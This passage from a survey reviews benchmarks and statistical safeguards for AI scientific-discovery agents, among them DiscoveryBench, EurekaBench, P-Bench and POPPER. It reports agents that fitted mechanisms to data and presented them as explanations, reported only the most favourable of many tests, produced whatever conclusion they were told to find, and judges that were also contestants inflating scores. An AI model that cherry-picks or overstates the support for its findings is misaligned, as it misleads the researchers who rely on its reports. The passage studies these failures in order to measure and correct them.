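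### Scores under changing judges

The best score in 2024 was 24.6 out of 100, achieved with GPT-4o by Reflexion, an agent that could see its own score and try again. Without such feedback, the best was 24.4, from a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and running code. The best agent without feedback scored 25 in economics, 23 in sociology, 7 in engineering and 0 in biology, where the tasks need more advanced statistics. Missing background knowledge also lowered scores. When the researchers added hints about archaeology, DataVoyager's score on those tasks rose from 9.9 to 25.4.

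DiscoveryBench later became the data-analysis test in a larger suite from Ai2, described in *AstaBench* (2025), which reports experiments with 57 agents. By March 2026 the best score on the AstaBench leaderboard was 33.7, according to *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026). The system presented in that paper averaged 37.3, but on a selection of 186 problems.

*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SciDisco-14B, a small model trained for this kind of analysis, which scored 35.2. The most recent figures come from *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 40 of the tasks into conversations where a simulated researcher approves the agent's plan and reviews its result. On the 32 tasks from the social sciences and humanities, GPT-6 Astra scored between 15 and 20, depending on the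 simulated researcher's personality.

| Agent | Score | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-4o | 24.4 | GPT-4 | Majumder and colleagues |
| Best on the AstaBench leaderboard | 33.7 | GPT-4o, by default | Gliozzo and colleagues |
| Agentics 2.0 | 37.3 | GPT-4o | Gliozzo and colleagues |
| SciDisco-14B | 35.2 | GPT-5 Mini | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, in conversation | 15–20 | GPT-6 Astra | Wu and colleagues |

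These scores cannot be compared directly because they came from different judges. GPT-4o scored 24.4 in the original experiments but 13.2 in the table by Xu and colleagues, where GPT-5 Mini was the judge. The agents' instructions may also have differed, so the change of judge may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the 11-point gap for the same model is larger than most differences one might want to interpret.

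The low score for GPT-6 Astra is even harder to interpret. Astra was running with low reasoning effort, on a small subset of tasks, in a format that the earlier agents were not tested in, so its score isn't good evidence that it analyses data worse than GPT-4o did in 2024. Astra scored 79% on Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a test of data investigations in biology. Measuring how much agents have improved on DiscoveryBench would require running old and new ones on the same tasks with the same judge.

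Comparing scores within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. Gliozzo and colleagues ran the ReAct baseline, and their system beat it with both of the language models they tried. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, which scored 20.0, and their training added 15 points under the same judge.

The model was trained on practice tasks built from open datasets. Each task has a hidden list of N steps that a sound analysis needs, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions. The model earns 1/(N + 1) for each step it completes and another 1/(N + 1) for a correct submission. With four steps, a run that completes three and then goes wrong earns 0.6, whereas a reward for the final answer alone would give 0. The improvement suggests that agents often fail because of poor analysis habits, which training can correct. Some of it may also come from learning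 to phrase findings the way the benchmark expects. On business data, the trained model scored 17.8, compared with 29.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. One version of the system by Gliozzo and colleagues, which read the tables but wrote no code, did about as well as the other versions on five datasets, including a set of six World Bank files with two rows and two columns each. It solved no tasks in the three survey datasets, which have roughly 9,000 to 13,000 rows. All versions did worst on questions that left out the variables, which Majumder and colleagues had also found harder than questions that left out the relationship. This is discouraging for hypothesis generation, because the agent usually has to work out which variables matter.

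### When several analyses are defensible

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) scores the choices an agent makes during its analysis, whereas DiscoveryBench scores only the conclusion. It contains 12 datasets with research questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. For each question, the agent has to decide which other influences to control for, how to represent them with the available columns, and which statistical model to fit. For example, a player's physique might affect the referee's decisions, and BMI could represent it.

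Competent analysts make different choices here, so Gu and colleagues recruited 11 of them to work independently and then review one another's decisions. The analysts also reviewed alternatives that GPT-4 had suggested. Their agreement rate was 80% for variables that people had proposed but only 13% for variables that GPT-4 had proposed. The resulting answer key contains 536 decisions and includes several acceptable approaches to each question.

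An agent's score combines precision, the share of its decisions that match the key, with coverage, the share of the key that it reaches in ten attempts:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A precision of 60% and a coverage of 20%, for example, give an F1 of 30%. The best F1 was 44.8%, from GPT-4o working step by step with the data. When models wrote the whole analysis in one go, they covered less than 13% of the acceptable statistical models and less than 27% of the acceptable ways to construct variables. They tended to repeat the same basic analysis. Looking at the data between steps helped somewhat.

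All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current agents from their scores. The design is still useful, because an agent that tries only one analysis can't tell whether its hypothesis depends on an arbitrary choice. However, Gu and colleagues didn't score how agents interpreted their results, so an agent could do well on BLADE and still draw the wrong conclusion.

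Writing an answer key by hand is slow, and automatic substitutes make many mistakes. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 565 tasks from scientific code repositories and used a language model to write a grading program for each. On 424 solutions to 50 other tasks, such programs agreed with human-written graders 87.5% of the time. A program that rejected every solution would have done nearly as well, because about 86% of the solutions were wrong.

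The automatic graders passed only 66.1% of the solutions that the human-written graders accepted. The same figures imply that the human-written graders rejected nearly half of the solutions that the automatic ones passed. Human answer keys also have faults. Moussa and colleagues corrected nine unclear instructions and two faulty reference programs in ScienceAgentBench, an older collection of similar tasks.

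### Prediction and insight

In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored predictive accuracy and scientific insight separately. They worked with specialists in each field to choose 26 partly solved problems from neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Each problem starts from a puzzling observation. In plasma physics, for example, different models of the same fusion reactor predict different power outputs under the same conditions.

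The agent runs experiments, usually in a simulator, and submits a mechanism: a written explanation, a program that makes predictions, and a log of its experiments. The evaluation has three parts:

- *Constraint tests* check the mechanism against assumptions that everyone in the field accepts. In the blood-pressure example, such an assumption might be that a drug can't act before the patient takes it. The mechanism fails if it contradicts even one.
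- *Predictive accuracy* measures how well the program predicts held-out data, on a scale from 0 to 100%.
- *Scientific insight* is the share of a list of expert-written questions that the mechanism can answer. There are 306 across the 26 problems. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, they include why ice deforms differently when it is compressed and when it is stretched.

The combined score is

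(prediction points + insight points) / (prediction criteria + insight questions)

if the mechanism passes every constraint test, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a problem has 4 prediction criteria and 12 insight questions. A mechanism that earns 2 points for prediction and answers 4 questions scores 6/16, or 37.5%. If it also violates one basic assumption, it scores 0.

| | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insight (%) | Problems with a failed constraint test (of 26) | Combined score (%) |
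|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 | 29.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 | 14.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 | 12.9 |
| Human reference | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 | 63.7 |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the human reference but answered far fewer of the insight questions. Six of the seven agents failed a constraint test on more than half of the problems. The test is strict, because two language models acted as judges and an objection from either meant failure, but the agents evidently fitted many of their mechanisms to the data without much regard for what those mechanisms implied.

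Accuracy was also a poor guide to insight when Geng and colleagues compared agents on the same problem. The rank correlation between accuracy and insight was only 0.20 (1 would mean identical rankings). In about 40% of the comparisons, the more accurate agent scored lower on insight. In astrophysics, five agents had nearly the same accuracy, between 67% and 70%, but their insight scores ranged from 34% to 63%. Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of explanatory power, would not have shown most of this difference.

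Specialists who read some of the experiment logs found a common pattern. In one problem about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of nerve connections until the output matched the target, then presented the result as an explanation. In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that one effect might be an artefact of the simulation but didn't run the experiment that would have settled the question. Agents also made some good decisions, such as abandoning mechanisms that contradicted the evidence.

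### How much of the gap is real

Each agent had four hours and one graphics processor per problem, whereas the human reference is the progress scientists have made on the problem so far, which may represent years of work. The human figures therefore don't show what a scientist would achieve under the same conditions. The human reference passes every constraint test partly because it comes from the same fields that supplied the constraints.

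The insight questions also favour people. Geng and colleagues drew them from recent human findings, questions those studies had left open, and suggestions by the specialists. The human reference naturally does well on the questions drawn from human findings, but it scored 69.7%, so the list goes beyond what people have already worked out.

The agents also didn't know what the judges would ask. When Claude Fable 5.1 received the questions in advance, the part of its combined score that came from insight rose by 32.5 percentage points on a neuroscience problem and by 15.8 on the fusion problem. A general reminder that a good mechanism should open up new research added 10.0 and 7.9 points. Some of the gap therefore seems to reflect what the agents were trying to do. Geng and colleagues fairly object that scientists don't get the questions in advance either. Two problems with one model are also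 too few to estimate the overall size of this effect.

The judging probably raises the agents' scores. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also contestants, and they could run further experiments to see whether an insight followed from a mechanism. Under a stricter rule that counted an insight only if the agent had stated and tested it, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so the judges had supplied much of the reasoning themselves. The specialists also found some of the verdicts too generous. A fusion researcher rated Fable's submission on the reactor problem above the others they had reviewed, but compared it to the work of a master's student.

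In at least one case, the task may have been flawed. On a problem about how worms navigate, GPT-6 Astra reported finding no mechanism. It explained that the simulator returned each nerve cell's voltage and calcium level, while the task asked about steering signals that the documentation didn't define. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a mechanism for the same problem but wrote in its log that it hadn't examined true left-right steering. The specialists' review lists both submissions as failures to test the behaviour in question. If Astra was right about the documentation, its failure was partly due to an unclear task, but the scoring gives no credit for pointing that out.

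EurekaBench also differs from table analysis in that its agents can run experiments. In a simulator, an agent can switch off a nerve connection or change a temperature and see what happens, whereas with the blood-pressure table it can only reanalyse existing data on 400 patients. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents design experiments than of how they analyse tables, but the difference between prediction and insight applies to tables as well.

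### Unlisted findings and remembered ones

Suppose the blood-pressure study had appeared in a journal and a benchmark asked which patient characteristic changes the drug's effect, with kidney function as the reference answer. An agent that instead found a real, unreported difference between younger and older patients would score at or near 0, even though its finding might be more valuable. Majumder and colleagues reduced this problem by wording their questions so that each should have only one answer, but nobody can check every alternative in a survey table with 62 columns. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that EurekaBench has the same limitation, since an insight gets no credit unless it answers one of the listed questions.

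The opposite error occurs when a model reproduces an answer memorized from the published paper. To estimate how often this happens, Majumder and colleagues had models guess the answers from the question and a description of the dataset alone. Llama-3 scored 11.5 this way, almost the same as the 11.6 that DataVoyager scored using Llama-3 with the data. An earlier version of GPT-4 scored 4.7. GPT-4o scored 0, but only because it refused to guess, so its score doesn't show whether it had memorized any answers.

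A correct guess could also come from general knowledge, since many findings in social science are what an informed person would expect. The test is from 2024, and there has been more chance for newer models to be trained on the same papers, and possibly on the benchmark, which has been public since then. Geng and colleagues blocked access to the original papers while their agents worked, but they couldn't rule out that the models had been trained on them.

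While reproducing the papers for DiscoveryBench, Majumder and colleagues found relationships that the data supported but the papers hadn't reported, and they turned some of these into tasks. A model can't have memorized those answers from the papers. If agents scored much lower on these tasks than on published findings of similar difficulty, recall would probably explain the higher scores on the published findings.

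## Testability, and false positives when agents test many hypotheses

Discovery agents write their own tests, so nearly every hypothesis they report is testable in some sense. The word can mean at least three things:

- *Code can check it on this table.* A program reads the rows and returns "supported" or "unsupported".
- *Fresh data could refute it.* The hypothesis covers people or objects outside the table, so a new sample could contradict it.
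- *An experiment could isolate the cause.* Researchers could change the supposed cause, leave everything else to chance, and see whether the outcome changes.

A statement can pass the check on the table but be untestable with new data or by experiment. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, a language model states that everyone in a 15-row table has a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156. It then writes a short program to check this, using the column names but not the values. Data from new patients can't refute the statement, because it covers only those 15 people, and it names no cause that an experiment could change. If the statement were about people in general, a single reading of 160 would refute it.

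The kidney hypothesis from the worked example is more testable, since records from another hospital could refute it. A trial that assigns the drug at random would give much stronger evidence that the drug causes the extra fall. It could also show that the drug works better in patients with impaired kidneys, but because a trial can't assign kidney function, the reason might be that those patients are older. An agent that reports a hypothesis as "supported" has usually only run the code on one table.

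### The arithmetic of search

Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses, as AutoDiscovery did on each dataset in its original experiments, and 50 of them are true. The agent declares a relationship real when p is below 0.05. Its tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a true relationship 80% of the time. On average, 50 × 0.80 = 40 true hypotheses pass, and so do 450 × 0.05 = 22.5 false ones. Of these 62.5 findings, 36% are false.

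The 5% threshold limits how many of the false hypotheses pass. It doesn't limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the relationships declared real, which is roughly

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

where α is the threshold and π is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. If only 10 of the 500 were true, 8 true and 24.5 false ones would pass, and 75% of the findings would be false. With 50 true hypotheses but only 30% power, the figure would be 60%. Nobody knows π for a real search, so a list of significant results says little about how many of them will hold up.

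An agent can also run many tests and report only one result. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving the coding agent Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. The agent scanned all the pairwise correlations and reported the strongest significant finding, that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). If the table had ten columns, it would have 45 pairs. The smallest of 45 independent p-values averages about 0.02 when no columns are related, so a p-value of 0.019 would be about what chance produces.

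### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 500 tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses most of the true relationships.

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure that limits the false discovery rate instead. The researcher chooses a tolerable rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank k for which

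p(k) ≤ (k / m) · q

The first k hypotheses then count as findings. Suppose an agent tests ten hypotheses with q = 0.05, and five of the p-values are below 0.05:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit (k/10 × 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.025 |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the first three hypotheses pass, even though the second misses its own limit. Without a correction all five would pass, and with Bonferroni only one would. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because its limit rises as more small p-values appear, and more small p-values suggest that there are real relationships in the data.

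The procedure requires the p-value of every test, including tests of hypotheses the agent dropped. The p-values must also be valid and come from tests that are independent or related in certain benign ways. An agent that tries several analyses and records only the best one violates both requirements.

Sample splitting, which holds back some of the rows for confirmation, needs less bookkeeping. A pattern found by searching stands out partly because of noise, and testing the same rows again doesn't remove that noise. Suppose the blood-pressure drug did nothing, and the 400 patients came from 20 clinics, each with 10 treated and 10 untreated patients. With a standard deviation of 10 units, the clinic with the best result would still show an extra fall of about 8 units on average in its treated patients. Testing the same 20 patients again would give the same difference, but the expected difference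 in new patients from that clinic is zero.

The table below compares these methods on the 500 hypotheses, assuming that all the true effects are equally strong and that the test statistics follow a normal distribution:

| Method | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, no correction | 40 | 22.5 | 36% |
| Bonferroni | 7 | 0.05 | under 1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 19 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
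| Half the rows to explore, half to confirm, p below 0.05 in both | 13 | 1.1 | 8% |

Splitting the data finds fewer true relationships than Benjamini–Hochberg because each test uses only half the rows. A test with 80% power on all the rows would have about 51% on half of them. But splitting works even if nobody knows how many hypotheses the agent tried on the first half. If many hypotheses are tested on the second half, those tests need their own correction for multiple testing.

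Reserved rows also no longer provide an independent test once an agent has seen how its hypotheses did on them and revised its ideas. R&D World describes a method, published in *Science*, for testing successive hypotheses on the same data without losing the statistical guarantees. Such methods limit how much each test reveals about the reserved data.

### Does AutoDiscovery correct for its 500 tests?

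Agarwal and colleagues describe no correction across the hypotheses in a search and no rows kept back for confirmation, so they apparently did neither. In one sample output, from a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, the code seems to have adjusted the p-values of several interactions (0.769 became 0.816), but that adjustment covers only the tests within a single experiment, not the rest of the search.

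The measure of surprise doesn't correct for the number of tests, because the language model judges each experiment's results separately. A p-value of 0.01 therefore looks just as convincing from the three-hundredth test as from the first. Experiments on subsets of the data also increase the number of possible hypotheses and leave fewer rows for each test.

If a chance result raises the model's belief in a hypothesis, the surprise is a false positive. The search may also dismiss a true relationship if the model's belief falls because a small subset shows no significant effect, and correcting for multiple tests would make this error more common.

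According to Ai2, researchers had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the hosted version of AutoDiscovery by late May 2026. If 90% of them were false and each was tested at a 5% significance threshold, about 2,070 false ones would have passed. A user can add the missing safeguard by giving AutoDiscovery only half the rows and testing the interesting hypotheses on the other half.

### When the p-value itself is wrong

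All of these corrections assume that each p-value comes from a suitable analysis. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can be trusted to carry out such an analysis. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. The agent receives a scientific question, a dataset and a description, but no hint about the method. It writes code in the statistical language R, reports a p-value and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no relationship.

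The answer key comes from rerunning the reference analysis, and experts checked every task. Miao and colleagues classed 222 tasks as hard, either because the method needs careful specification or because they had added flaws, such as outliers, to the data.

They used two scores. The Raw score requires only the right decision at the 0.05 level. The Strict score also requires a p-value close to the reference. Since p-values bunch together near zero, Miao and colleagues convert them to a scale of standard errors,

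z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and allow a difference of less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, for example, an agent passes with any value between about 0.008 and 0.05. The average scores over three runs, in per cent, were:

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
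| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 58.3% of the hard tasks, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two possible answers. One cancer task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the tumour's purity. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme outliers but still fitted a linear regression, and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based test, which outliers affect much less, found no significant relationship. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

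The Strict score may also be too harsh. Miao and colleagues accept that several methods can be defensible for the same task, yet only one p-value counts as correct in P-Bench. Some of the gap between Raw and Strict may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about methods.

Fisher-R1 is a Qwen2.5-Coder model with further training in hypothesis testing. Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 artificial tasks with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, so that the correct p-value was always known. The model first learned from 3,851 worked analyses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the data and checked a method's assumptions before applying it. It then practised by trial and error, with 90% of the reward based on how close its p-value was to the correct one and 10% on its decision.

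With this training, the smaller 7-billion-parameter version raised its Strict success rate from 29.2% to 49.9%, with one run per task. Much of the gain came from completing more tasks, as operational failures fell from 43.5% of tasks to 8.5%. Wrong choices of method fell less, from 11.8% to 6.8%. The model still succeeded on only 23.1% of tasks with deliberately flawed data. Of its 213 remaining failures, 78 involved the design or specification of the analysis and 65 involved the handling of bad data.

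P-Bench tests one hypothesis at a time and doesn't require correction for multiple tests. An agent that made no errors on it could still report many false positives across 500 tests.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

An agent can also produce false positives with a single hypothesis, by trying several valid analyses and reporting only the most favorable result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured this by randomly assigning an imaginary treatment to real records from four databases, including ones on Amazon products and Formula 1 drivers. The true effect was zero, so any significant effect was a false positive.

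Each of eleven language models analysed 240 such experiments. The question was always whether the treatment had an effect, but the model could choose which earlier characteristics to adjust for, such as a product's past reviews. Such adjustments reduce noise when the characteristics predict the outcome. The model had ten rounds to refine its choice, under one of two rules:

- *Search on the complete data.* The model saw the estimate and p-value of each analysis on all the data and chose which to report.
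- *Lock before reveal.* The data arrived in ten batches. The model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes, which could then influence only the analysis of later batches.

Searching on the complete data gave false positives in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, when the expected rate was 5%. Under lock before reveal, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. Averaged across all the models, the rate was 11.1% for searching on the complete data, 6.8% for lock before reveal, and 7.5% for the models' first analyses, made before they had seen any results.

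To check that the timing made the difference, He and colleagues took the analyses proposed under lock before reveal, ran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate went back up to 8.8–12.1%. Even the first analyses exceeded 5%, and the reason is less clear. Chance may explain part of it, because lock before reveal had almost exactly the expected error rate in a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments.

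This search varied only the analysis used to estimate a single effect. Ten adjusted estimates of the same effect tend to agree because they use the same patients, customers or drivers with the same treatment assignments. Testing ten independent false hypotheses, by contrast, would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The rise to 11% is therefore a poor guide to the false positive rate when an agent can also change the outcome, the subgroup and the explanation.

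Lock before reveal also uses data more efficiently than splitting. When there was a real effect, a version of the method that pooled useful adjustments gave confidence intervals 13–17% narrower than an analysis with no adjustment. Setting aside three of the ten batches for the search made the intervals 2–7% wider. But the guarantee depends on random assignment with known probabilities, which most existing tables lack.

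Scientists who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out that this fails when a language model supplies the data, for instance by judging from food diaries which day had fewer calories. A researcher can quietly change the prompt until the labels show the desired effect. They propose that researchers commit to the prompt and the plan, then run both on the first suitable model released afterwards.

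Thomas and colleagues tested this on 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, using two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In the first, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people. In the second, they compared the calories in two consecutive days of food diaries. Of the configurations that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% in the first task and 72.7% in the second did not produce one on the next model. In a preregistered test on the next model to appear, Grok 4.20, six of seven configurations did not produce a false effect.

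The diary result is weaker than it looks. A configuration counted as a false effect if it picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which a fair coin would do about 31% of the time. Some of the "effects" were probably noise, which would often disappear on another model anyway. The proposal also covers only labels that a model creates. If an agent is searching a finished table, waiting for a new model gives it no new rows to test on.

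### POPPER and sequential tests

Some hypotheses are too general for one test. A claim that a gene regulates an immune signal has consequences for protein binding, gene activity and disease, and each can be tested in a different dataset. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER for such cases. The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. For each hypothesis, POPPER repeats these steps:

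1. One agent derives a consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test. It sees the names and descriptions of the columns but not the values.
2. A language model checks that the test is relevant to the main hypothesis.
3. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value* and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops when the product is large enough or the budget runs out.

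The conversion is

e = κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

A small p-value gives a large e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so multiplying e-values is like betting repeatedly at fair odds. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 dollars. Similarly, if the agent declares a finding only when the product reaches 1/α, the chance of a false positive is at most α, even though the agent decides after each test whether to continue.

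Huang and colleagues give the example that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), an immune signalling protein. With α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10. Their figures fit κ = 0.5:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to proteins linked to IL-2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 and IL-2 genes are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
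| Variants that alter ZAP70's activity also affect IL-2 | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare mutations in ZAP70 go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The third test produced no p-value, and the final product implies that POPPER counted it as p = 1. An unsuccessful test therefore halves the product, so an agent cannot keep trying tests without penalty until one succeeds.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets so that no relationship remained. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a false-positive limit of 10%, POPPER wrongly validated 10.3% of hypotheses on DiscoveryBench and 8.2% and 8.5% on two sets of gene hypotheses. It detected 58–64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, had a false-positive rate of 17–31%. POPPER did about as well as nine computational biologists and was almost ten times faster, though nine people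 is a small sample.

The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions that the agents may break. Each test must follow from the main hypothesis, or a significant result is not evidence for that hypothesis. Without the relevance check, the false positive rate rose to 34% on the IL-2 hypotheses, and with the weaker model Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 78%. The agents also must not have been trained on the test data, which is hard to ensure for well-known public databases. A model trained on text that reports an association can use that information to pick a test likely to succeed.

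Shuffling the columns removes confounding along with every other relationship between them, so the measured error rates cover only errors from chance and faulty analysis. Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the hypothesis of interest. It labels a hypothesis that fails its tests "unvalidated" and never declares one false.

The 10% limit applies to each hypothesis separately. If POPPER tested the 500 hypotheses from the earlier example, it could validate up to 45 false ones alongside about 32 true ones. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work.

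### Adversarial experiments and tolerance for error

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that better statistics on existing data will not be enough. A coding agent can run its code to see whether it works, and each failure rules something out. An agent analysing a table can't test its hypotheses against the world in this way, so more analysis mostly gives it more ways to support an explanation.

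Two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other was told to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

The example shows how easily an agent can produce the answer it was asked for, but the two results conflict less than their p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an association that small. The example is also only one pair of analyses, by agents told to reach a particular conclusion.

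Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's analysis should come with the best attempt to disprove it. Scientists used to skip many such checks because they took time, but an agent can run them almost as quickly as it produced the claim. Reviewers could also use agents to try to disprove a paper's main result. Fa and Culjak welcome POPPER as a step in this direction, but object that its "experiments" reanalyse existing databases. They want agents to help design physical experiments that would give different results under competing explanations.

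The best reply is that exploration can tolerate errors if confirmation follows. Bodhisattwa Majumder, one of AutoDiscovery's developers, takes roughly this position in *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*. He says that a surprising result is "worth looking at" and that one or two such results might merit a paper. Ai2 reports that researchers at a cancer centre checked one AutoDiscovery signal in other datasets and in the laboratory.

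The arithmetic supports this reply. If researchers retest the 62.5 uncorrected findings on a new sample of the same size, 32 true findings and about one false one pass, so only 3% of the confirmed findings are false. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the first sample would have kept only 19 true findings. A strict correction during exploration can discard relationships that a later test would have confirmed. Fa and Culjak largely agree with the principle, since they would treat an agent's unconfirmed outputs as hypotheses.

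The disagreement is about what researchers do next. If they follow up with another quick analysis, 22.5 false leads hardly matter, but if each lead takes months of laboratory work to check, the false ones waste a lot of work. Researchers may also publish the first result without confirming it, because it already looks finished.

Confirming an association does not always test whether it is causal. People who spend more time outdoors tend to have more vitamin D and may also be less depressed for other reasons, so the association between vitamin D and depression could reappear in every new survey even if vitamin D had no effect on depression. A trial that assigned supplements at random could test whether it has one.

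## Ratings of novelty, surprise and interest by experts and models

A trial might confirm that a drug works better in patients with impaired kidneys, but specialists may have known this for years. Statistical tests don't show whether a finding is new, so researchers ask people or language models to rate hypotheses for novelty, surprise, interest and usefulness.

### New to whom?

A hypothesis can be new to the model that proposed it, to the person rating it, or to the literature. AutoDiscovery checks whether a result is new to the model by prompting the model for its belief about the hypothesis before the experiment. The same check works for people if they answer before seeing the result, because people often overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it.

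Novelty to the literature is harder to check, because nobody has read all of it and failing to find earlier work is weak evidence that none exists. The result also depends on how thoroughly the rater searches. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models, whereas previous studies had only asked experts how novel such ideas seemed. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed heavily from it. None of these documents credited its source, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching such copying.

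### Explanation first or surprise first

Liu and colleagues say researchers should put explanatory power before novelty when judging a hypothesis. They define a hypothesis as a proposed explanation, and people often want an explanation whether or not it is new. A rejected college applicant, for example, wants to know the real reason, even if it is ordinary. Liu and colleagues also consider interest subjective and note that people are bad at predicting which ideas will succeed.

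They did collect ratings of novelty and plausibility for HypoBench, from GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 5. Averaged over the four models that wrote the hypotheses, three of the methods compare as follows:

| Source of the hypotheses | Novelty | Plausibility | Accuracy on data from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers only | 2.1 | 4.2 | 61% |
| Repeated revision against the data | 2.8 | 3.8 | 68% |
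| Papers and data combined | 2.5 | 4.1 | 76% |

Of the three groups of hypotheses, the one rated most novel was also rated least plausible, and neither rating alone was enough to identify the group that predicted best. This supports measuring explanatory power directly.

Agarwal and colleagues face a different problem, because AutoDiscovery has to choose where to search next. A search that rewarded explained variation would tend to return to strong, familiar relationships, such as the one between age and blood pressure. They argue that "interesting" and "useful" are no better as guides because, unlike surprise, they lack a clear definition. They concede that surprising a language model is only a proxy for novelty to people, and suggest adding information from the literature, such as citations.

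The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about finished hypotheses and the other is about the search for them. It is reasonable to search for surprising hypotheses if someone then checks what they explain.

Scientists seem to give the most weight to whether a hypothesis is likely to be true when they choose what to pursue. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. In a regression on willingness to pursue a hypothesis, its perceived probability of being true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated these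 as less novel. This preference may be sensible caution or a bias towards safe projects, and the survey results don't show which.

### Did people share the model's surprise?

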